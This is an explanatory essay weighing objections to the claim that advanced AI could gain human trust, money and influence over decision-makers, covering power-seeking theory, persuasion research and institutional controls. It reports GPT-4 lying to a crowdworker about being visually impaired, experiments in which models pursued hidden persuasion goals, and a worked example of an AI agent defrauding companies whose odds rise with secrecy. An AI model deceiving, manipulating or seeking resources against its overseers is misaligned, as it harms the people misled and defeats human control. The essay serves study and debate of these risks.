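# Objections to the claim that advanced AI would gain human trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers

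## The claim and the main objections

Many researchers expect companies to build AI systems that act on their own for long periods. Some of them worry about what such a system might do if it pursued a goal that nobody wanted it to have. It could cause harm by working through people, without using weapons or breaking into computers. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that future AI systems with undesirable goals "could gain human trust, acquire financial resources, influence key decision-makers, and form coalitions" with people and other AI systems.

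The article appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024 and has 25 authors. They include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, whom the University of Oxford (2024) described as the world's most-cited computer scientist when it announced the paper. Among the others are the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication. The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) notes that the release coincided with an international summit on AI safety in Seoul. The article, described in its text as a "short consensus paper", is mostly about remedies. It recommends that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally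 capable systems. The sentence about trust and money belongs to a short passage on how people might lose control of AI, which cites earlier work and reports no new experiment.

An AI system could gain any one of trust, money, influence over decision-makers and coalition partners without gaining the others. Trust here means that people act on the system's output without checking it. Money could come from honest trade as well as from fraud, and a program that sells things well may need no more confidence from its customers than any shop does. Influence over decision-makers is narrower than influence over the public, since it concerns a minister, a general or a chief executive whose single decision binds many others. People need a reason to join a coalition with an AI system, such as pay, conviction or fear, but two copies of the same system might cooperate with much less bargaining.

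Bengio and colleagues claim only that advanced AI "could" gain human trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers. They attach no probability to this, and they concede that current systems still lack important capabilities. Someone would first have to build highly autonomous systems, and some of those systems would have to pursue undesirable goals. A malicious person might give them such goals, or the goals might arise by accident, if the reward signal used in training captured only part of what the developers meant or if the system met situations that its training data never covered. In their account, the systems would also have to use these strategies "with sufficient skill" before people would find it difficult to intervene. They say little about that skill, beyond observing that AI is making progress in hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning, and citing a survey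 of AI agents and another of AI deception.

### Why almost any goal might make money and influence useful

The claim rests on the premise that money and influence help with nearly every goal, so an AI system would have reason to acquire them even if it did not crave power. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. Money would buy it chess books and tutoring, so getting money becomes a subgoal, and nothing in the robot's aim rules out manipulation or theft. Influence over people is also useful for many goals. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a language model could in principle succeed at any task by getting a person to do part of it. They mention that GPT-4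 once asked a crowdworker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why, the model claimed to be a visually impaired person.

Developers could try to remove power-seeking behaviour by penalising it during training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, doubt that this is simple, because seeking power often produces results that earn reward, and the training might therefore favour forms of it that are harder to notice.

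In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful to agents but argues that this does not show they would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. One could reply that Bengio and colleagues are talking about systems whose goals are already undesirable, and which may lack these scruples. But some undesirable goals are only slightly so. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would, as Thorstad notes, count as misaligned on most definitions, but it is hard to see why it would try to take anyone's savings. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour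 to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a reply in a chat may not match what an agent does over many steps with money at stake.

The premise has a mathematical version too, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues cite. It defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

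Here V* is the total reward that the best course of action yields from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Thorstad illustrates the main result with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right that offers more options, or shut down permanently. Among all the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the right-hand room as favour the left, and at least as many favour either room as favour shutdown.

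Thorstad objects that a real agent has one set of rewards and never acts on the reshuffled ones. He also replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the same theorem implies that most agents should go there and stay. If a sophisticated agent would avoid Dreamland despite its many options, then the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour. The theorem itself covers only keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues make the further conjecture that agents would go on to amass resources at other people's expense.

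In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the premise but doubts how much it predicts, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the premise is a reason to watch present systems for power-seeking, but only observation can settle whether they do it.

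### Influence that people hand over

Bengio and colleagues also write that AI systems need not plot for influence if it is "freely handed over". As the systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may feel forced to use them widely and cut back on expensive human checks of their decisions, to avoid being outcompeted by rivals that do. A bank that pays someone to review every loan its software approves, for example, will have higher costs and answer applicants more slowly than a bank that doesn't.

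Doubts about AI's ability to persuade people don't rule out this route, because nobody has to persuade the bank to give an AI system a role. The route depends on competition outweighing caution and on how readily professionals and officials come to rely on AI advice. It would cause harm only if the systems also went wrong once they held these roles.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

People use the words "influence", "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more, which can be extended to illustrate all three. Influence is any effect on what a person believes or does. If the coach charges a fee for missed sessions and the client turns up to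 avoid it, the coach has influenced the client without changing his mind about exercise. Persuasion works through the client's own thinking, as when the coach explains the proven health benefits and the client, who could have dismissed them, is convinced. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, as when the coach invents a medical danger or shames the client about his body.

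El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into manipulation and "rational persuasion", but admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. A coach may cite a sound study and shame the client within the same minute, and an experiment that records only whether the client's view changed cannot show which of the two changed it. Manipulation by AI is harder still to identify, because definitions of manipulation usually mention intention, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by looking at what the behaviour depends on. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true output but produces false output where rewards or instructions favour it.

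It is at least as important to distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations they also instructed it to use manipulative techniques, and in others they instructed it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

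A second language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they had not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, though both did better than the cards. The number of manipulative phrases is evidently a poor guide to how often a model changes people's views. The 8.8% figure also does not show how the model behaves unprompted, because the researchers had still given it a side to argue and a goal to conceal. Bengio and colleagues call for tests of propensity as well, and warn that advanced systems might behave differently when evaluated.

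### The objections

Critics say that Bengio and colleagues assume advanced AI would be skilled at gaining trust and influence, which is the point in dispute. Such skill may not be attainable when people can check a claim, ask a colleague or walk away. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much better at this sort of vigilance than is commonly thought.

Another objection is that persuasion experiments are weak evidence that an AI could gain power, because shifting a stranger's answer on a 100-point scale is very different from getting a ministry to change its policy. Jones and Bergen, who take the risks seriously, acknowledge that language models might add almost nothing to what advertisers and campaigners already do, either because the best human messages are just as good or because messages on opposite sides cancel out.

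Another objection, as much moral as factual, is that the claim is paternalistic. On this view, warning that a machine will fool people treats them as gullible, and the obvious remedies would let someone else decide what adults may hear and whom they may trust.

These objections can succeed or fail separately. For example, even if people are hard to persuade, they might still hand over their decisions to AI to save money, and a warning about this can be true even if it is condescending.

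### What would count as evidence

Because the claim is about what future systems could do, a current system's poor performance cannot refute it. A single success also proves less than it seems to. A test of skill is informative when it compares the system with capable people attempting the same task, before an audience that has something to lose. In the American version of the policy task, participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues could donate part of a three-dollar bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had invented. Their choices are stronger evidence than survey answers, but they leave open the result's external validity, that is, whether it holds in ordinary life.

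Liking a chatbot is weak evidence of trust. Stronger evidence would be people continuing to rely on a system after it had misled them, or when relying on it put them at a disadvantage. Evidence that a system can acquire money would be profits from real customers after all costs, though it would also matter whether the system or its owner controlled the proceeds. Jones and Bergen cite the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent $25 million to criminals who had used generative AI to pose as the chief financial officer. The case shows how much money people can steal by using a false identity, but the goal was the criminals' own and they received the money.

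Evidence of influence on decision-makers would be decisions that differ from those similar officials or professionals made without the AI. Evidence of coalitions would be agents that help one another, or recruit a person, against the wishes of whoever runs them. In such cases the instructions matter as much as the outcome. Bullying a supplier shows capability if the agent was ordered to win at any cost, but propensity if it starts doing so during an ordinary errand. The fear about undesirable goals depends on propensity.

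## Is the necessary skill assumed?

The usual reason for expecting future AI systems to be skilled at gaining trust and influence is that they would be more intelligent than people. Critics think that this skips some steps, and their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim holds only if some future AI systems could be good enough at gaining trust and influence to get past the people who would want to stop them.
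2. The main reason to expect this is that future systems will be more intelligent than people in general.
3. General intelligence would have this result only if it made a system far better at moving people, and if skill at moving people were enough to gain control of money and decisions.
4. Nobody has shown either of these things, and there are grounds for doubting both.
5. The claim therefore needs support that Bengio and colleagues have not given it.

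Someone could accept all five statements and still believe the claim, since an unsupported claim may be true. Direct evidence that AI systems influence people better than skilled humans do would provide much of the missing support, even if nobody could explain how intelligence led to that ability.

### Bostrom's superpower and its early critics

The best-known early version of the inference is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, they are the abilities to improve its own intelligence, plan strategically, manipulate people, hack computers, invent technology and make money. Manipulating people would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted.

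Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. To qualify, an AI would have to outdo all the world's advertisers, diplomats and swindlers put together, not just the best salesperson alive. Bengio and colleagues' argument requires much less than this, so showing that Bostrom's superpower is far-fetched is not enough to refute it.

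Bostrom did not assume that an AI would start out with such powers, but thought that one with strong skills in AI research might use them to build social skills for itself. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* treats "Superpower" as a separate premise from instrumental convergence and the thesis that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. A reader can therefore agree that money and influence would be useful to almost any AI and still doubt that an AI could get them.

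The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over their surroundings, but Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to humans what a human is to a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control their lives.

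The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply the following year, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argues that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage, since humans have one over chimpanzees even though humans have many limits. It also emphasizes speed, since AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

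Speed helps less when the work depends on other people. A minister may still want a night to consider a decision, however quickly the AI prepared its case. MIRI concedes a similar limit in physics, where building a particle accelerator might delay a discovery more than slow thinking would. It also lists questions that defenders of Bostrom's argument have to answer, including whether an AI that kept improving its own programming would also improve at things like social manipulation, or whether those abilities would lag far behind. Critics say this is one of the steps missing from the argument.

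Davis also argued that a master manipulator would need a good grasp of what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would put people off. He could not see why it would then be hard to make the AI follow that morality. MIRI replied that one can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. MIRI seems to be right, since successful swindlers know how an honest person would behave.

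### Why listeners may be hard to exploit

Hugo Mercier gives reasons to expect that even a clever speaker would have trouble persuading people, mainly in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he traces the basic argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication survives in a species only if both sides gain from it on average. Otherwise, speakers who gained nothing would evolve to stop sending messages, or listeners who regularly came off worse would evolve to stop receiving them, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Humans rely on what others tell them for nearly everything they do, so listening must have benefited them. Mercier argues that this was possible only because people could tell good information from bad.

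Mercier thinks humans became more willing to listen to one another as they evolved, rather than starting out gullible and growing more suspicious in an arms race, as people often imagine. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. If our common ancestor with them was similarly wary, humans became more receptive over time, and could do so safely because they were also getting better at checking what they were told. He calls the result "open vigilance". People compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the argument for it and consider who is speaking. A good argument can change their views substantially. In laboratory studies, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily once someone shows them why it is wrong.

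Mercier also separates beliefs that guide behaviour from beliefs that people hold sincerely but hardly act on. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet, or contact a journalist anonymously. But many people who believe in a vast government conspiracy talk about it openly, as if they were in no danger. If he is right, an AI system that got people to profess strange things would still be a long way from getting them to hand over money or break rules for it.

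Mercier also argues from history that attempts at mass persuasion have mostly failed. During the Second World War, he says, German propagandists tried to discredit the BBC because they knew that Germans no longer believed their own side's propaganda. He infers that even opposition to vaccination, an apparent counterexample, starts as unease, which people then use stories to justify. Nearly every society, he says, has a few per cent of people who firmly oppose vaccination and a larger group who hesitate, but their reasons differ widely from place to place. People once feared that smallpox inoculation would turn them into cows, and more recently that a vaccine would cause autism.

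*Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI researcher Beth Barnes (2021), collects American evidence that points the same way. Barnes noted that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, and that political canvassing seemed to have small effects, if any. The propaganda studies she looked at found that vote share shifted by around one or two percentage points, though people had often watched only minutes of propaganda a week. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, also had little success, although Barnes suspected that its staff ran it badly.

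This may offer only limited protection against an AI system. Dawkins's argument is about averages, so it allows for many individual victims, and fraud exists in every society. Propaganda has failed to push people in directions they did not want to go, but an AI system that sought more responsibility might only need to find and agree with managers who already wanted to cut their staff.

### Long relationships and fluent machines

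The historical record also consists largely of short messages to large audiences. Barnes argued that a shortage of human time has limited persuasion, because there are too few people to give every voter or customer a patient personal adviser. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do. An AI system could hold a great many conversations at once and continue each for months, so it might have a large effect even if it were no more persuasive than a charismatic person.

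She described three things that such a system might achieve, each with about half of the people who used it:

- A highly persuasive AI would win the trust of people who knew that it might be lying and could fake its evidence. For the next few days they would rather get their information from it than from anywhere else.
- A companion would form an emotional bond with its user over some months, and would then sway the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner does.
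- An assistant would prove so reliable on everyday matters that its user also relied on it where the user could not check, and let it filter the news.

She estimated the chance that each would become technically possible, with perhaps $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Her estimates, which she called "very made-up", were 15% for the highly persuasive AI and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. She also thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from more standard failures to align AI with human aims.

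The assistant is the hardest case for Mercier, because its user would trust it for reasons he considers sensible. Mercier says that when news is broadly plausible, people judge it mainly by its source. An assistant that has been right about train times, tax forms and a child's rash for two years has earned trust by that standard. If it then gave false advice on one important matter, the user would have little reason to suspect it. Human confidence tricksters use the same method, but it takes them years of work on each victim.

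The checks may also respond to the wrong cues when the speaker is a machine. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, starts from the view that people tend to accept what they hear unless something gives them a reason to doubt it. When a person talks fluently about a difficult subject, they usually know it, and when they help patiently, they usually mean well, because both take effort. A language model produces fluent and patient text with almost no effort. It also has no visible stake in the outcome, so it lacks one of the main cues that make people wary of a salesperson. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they do not indicate what they would in a person.

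This was a hypothesis when Maynard published it in January 2026. The paper offers predictions for others to test, including a speculative one that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, which would matter for the claim about key decision-makers. It covers assistants that developers meant to be helpful and sets deliberate manipulation aside, but a system with undesirable goals would presumably be just as fluent and could imitate the helpfulness. Maynard also points out that much of people's vigilance is learned. People grew sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century and may do the same with chatbots, in which case the weakness would be temporary, though the theory gives no estimate of how long it would last.

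### Does persuasion have a low ceiling?

In some activities, extra ability soon stops helping. Two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however clever they are, whereas in chess extra skill keeps helping for much longer. Sceptics suspect that persuasion has a fairly low ceiling, partly because it is so hard to learn from results. A chess program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each, but a campaigner who talks to a voter in March may never find out how she voted in November, or whether the conversation affected her vote. Politicians whom people call brilliant have usually risen once, in one country, and it is hard to say how much of that was timing.

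Barnes acknowledged that the opinions people give a developer straight after a conversation may not last and may not be what they believe. She still thought the training feasible. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations, and developers could survey some of the same people again later.

Chaos theory offers another reason to expect a ceiling. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in what one knows about the present grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and it grows at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ, which happens at time

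T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the starting information. If errors doubled every day, knowing a person's state of mind a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten days. No one has established that human decisions behave like this, and a manipulator would not have to forecast them so far ahead. It could talk to the person again the next morning and adjust. The argument works better against a plan that has to run for months without correction.

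Sceptics can also argue from evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on persuading others and not being fooled, and hardly on proving theorems, so we would expect humans to be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think that human performance is already near the limit and that persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains however able the persuader is, because the outcome is partly random. The self-interest condition is important, and they complain that participants in one well-known set of tests either had nothing to lose or could at most give up a £20 bonus to charity,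 which many people do willingly. Such results are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the best humans have reached that limit. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) asks whether a person who had only seen one village could have predicted someone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. The group also points to the forecasting of world events, where an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the upper limit. Researchers later found amateurs who did better, and teams of those amateurs with simple software did better still. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, adds the example of predicting protein structures, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy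 and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

The protein example is weaker than it seems because people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious of a system that tries to predict or influence them. The history of forecasting is more relevant, though the gains there were modest and gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as already false or soon to be. That assessment depends on experiments with expert persuaders, and on whether any participants really acted against their own interest.

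### Power that comes from position

Even if an AI system became extremely persuasive, it would still need access to something worth controlling. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people get it mostly from technology and knowledge that others have built up. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. Within a society, too, the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, and a brilliant physicist may spend a career working for a minister who could not understand the work.

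*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. Rulers hire physicists because they need them, and an AI could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The point about hiring is fair, because someone who pays a contractor doesn't have to win the contractor's trust. But the AI would first need money and a way to spend it, and people can withhold both.

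Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to do that. They accept that AI will keep growing more capable, but want to prevent that capability from turning into power. One of the methods they borrow from computer security is "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. For instance, an AI system that handles a firm's small invoices might be able to pay no more than £500. It could not send £50,000 by itself, however persuasive its emails were. The firm could also audit the system, monitor it for unusual behaviour and make its actions reversible.

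An AI could get round a £500 limit by persuading someone with a higher one. Firms already guard against this among their own staff by requiring two signatures or a call back to a known number. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who must approve every action tends to approve without checking. They also write that control is much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Their confidence in institutions therefore depends partly on their prediction about persuasion, and some of the barriers would weaken if that prediction were wrong.

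The AI Futures Project worries instead that institutions will fail to limit AI's access because their members are already using it. In its view, the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious ones. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any red flags still makes the decision, so these figures don't show that users obey AI. But the group notes that much of this use has bypassed institutions, and a hospital can't limit a chatbot's access if it doesn't know its doctors are using one.

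### How many people would have to give in?

Evidence that propaganda fails mostly concerns its average effect, but an AI system might need to persuade only a few people. A fraudster can send ten thousand emails and live on three replies. Some writers imagine a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that a handful of capable people become attached to. Those people might then improve it, introduce it to politicians or discredit its opponents, without the AI having to plan much. However, the people with the most to give away are usually better protected than the average target of fraud. They have staff, lawyers and rivals who would notice odd behaviour, and they are used to strangers wanting something from them.

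The same writers point to Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler as proof that a person can gain enormous power largely by persuading others. Each was unusually determined, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. But each also depended on war or national crisis, and equally determined people who failed are mostly forgotten. Defenders of the claim answer that an AI could also wait for a crisis, or back many human allies at once and drop the ones who failed. The examples show that people can hand vast power to a persuasive individual, but not that anyone, human or machine, could reliably make this happen.

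An invented example shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose that an AI agent's goal is to get a company to pay a large sum into an account under the agent's control. It has to win an employee's confidence, get the employee to request the payment, get a manager to approve it, and keep the accountants from noticing until the money has gone. Let each step have a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones worked. The chance that the whole plan works is then

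0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

A sceptic can take comfort from this, since the plan fails fifteen times out of sixteen. Now suppose that the agent tries it at twenty companies and that no attempt affects any other. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)^20 ≈ 0.72, or about 72%.

In practice the attempts would affect one another. If the first company to foil the plan warned all the others, and everyone's wariness halved the chance of each step to 25%, a later attempt would succeed only about 0.4% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in twenty would fall to about 13%. If the company's owners could also trace the agent and switch it off after the first failure, the overall chance would return to 6.25%, the same as for a single attempt. Secrecy would make success more likely. If each failed attempt had only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered and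 setting off the warning, the overall chance would be about 42%.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they rely on the same trick. If one trick in sixteen works on everybody and the rest work on nobody, using a single trick twenty times is no better than using it once. An agent that learned from its failures would do better. The numbers are all made up, but the agent's skill on its first attempt is held fixed, so the range from 6% to 72% in the chance of success comes entirely from assumptions about detection, warning and learning.

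### What argument can settle

Reasoning alone can show that social power doesn't follow automatically from general intelligence. This puts the burden of evidence on those who claim that advanced AI would gain such power, but reasoning alone can't refute the claim. Mercier's argument explains why people aren't helpless, but not how often a patient and well-informed speaker would succeed, and the case for a ceiling doesn't establish how high it is.

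Those points can be tested, and so can Maynard's hypothesis. It would gain support if people were slower to doubt a fluent machine than a person who made the same false statement, but would lose support if that difference disappeared with experience of chatbots. Organisations could run drills, like those many already use for fraudulent emails, to find out how many of their staff would bend a rule for a plausible AI and how many would report the attempt.

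## Text conversations against debaters and canvassers

Early experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported in *measuring model persuasiveness* that short essays by its model Claude 3 Opus changed readers' opinions about as much as essays by people who were not persuasion experts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were almost equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied a lot between studies, and five of the seven tested models of the GPT-3 or GPT-4 generation. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a more striking result in 2024, when conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories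 by about 20% and the reduction lasted at least two months. They did not test whether a well-informed person could have done the same.

Critics had little reason to drop their objection when chatbots were only as persuasive as ordinary people. Since then, researchers have found ways to make chatbots more persuasive and have tested them against professional canvassers and competitive debaters.

### How to make a chatbot more persuasive

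For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their view, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no conversation with a model trying to persuade them.

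| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second AI system that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

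The small gain from computing power suggests that persuasiveness doesn't simply follow from intelligence, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable at most things. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version also beat two models that the researchers believed to be much larger.

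This is not very reassuring, since a developer who wanted a persuasive model could train one for the purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues did so with a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with GPT-4o as of August 2024. Barnes had imagined a budget that would pay for 30 million training conversations, so some of the gains she expected turned out to be much cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues report that further training of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%.

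The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

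Falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Anthropic had found the opposite in 2024, when models allowed to invent facts were the most persuasive, but those models wrote single essays and could not be questioned. Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence fits better with the explanation that models made errors because they produced so many claims so quickly.

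### The contest with human experts

Most of the same team then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

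In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten statements about British policy, such as that the UK should keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. A website then paired each participant with an AI or a human persuader, who argued for the statement by text. The researchers did not tell participants which they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the statement again.

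A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic, to show how much people's answers drift when nobody is trying to change them. As an invented example, suppose two groups start at the same level of agreement, and one ends at 52 after the neutral chat while the other ends at 62 after talking to a debater. The debater's effect is then 10 percentage points. This is an average, so everyone could have moved ten points, or one person in five could have moved fifty while the rest didn't move.

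The researchers tested six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instructed them to concentrate on information. The human competitors ranged from random members of the public to 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom had been world champions. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

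| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
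| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament players and debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, averaging between £8 and £10, that increased with their effect relative to the AI's. The debaters chose the issues by voting for those they expected to argue best.

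Skill and preparation helped the humans less than one might expect. The elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public, a smaller gap than the AI's lead over the debaters. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that human persuaders are all close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, but the AI's results show that greater persuasiveness was possible.

No individual appeared to match the AI either. The best debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. These estimates are rough because each persuader had a limited number of conversations, and the statistical method pulls the estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if everyone were as good as the AI. Still, a few dozen debaters and canvassers don't represent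 the most charismatic people in history, whom the AI Futures Project had in mind when it doubted that humans were near the limit.

The AI's lead held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants examined. The AI also led among people who were well informed about the issue, but by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed. This is some evidence against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated people might be easier to influence, though knowing about one issue, such as pensions, is a narrow kind of sophistication.

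To see whether people could learn from the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points in the equivalent comparison before the coaching.

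### An AI that has to wait

The elite debaters typed about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers tested an AI that wrote about 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

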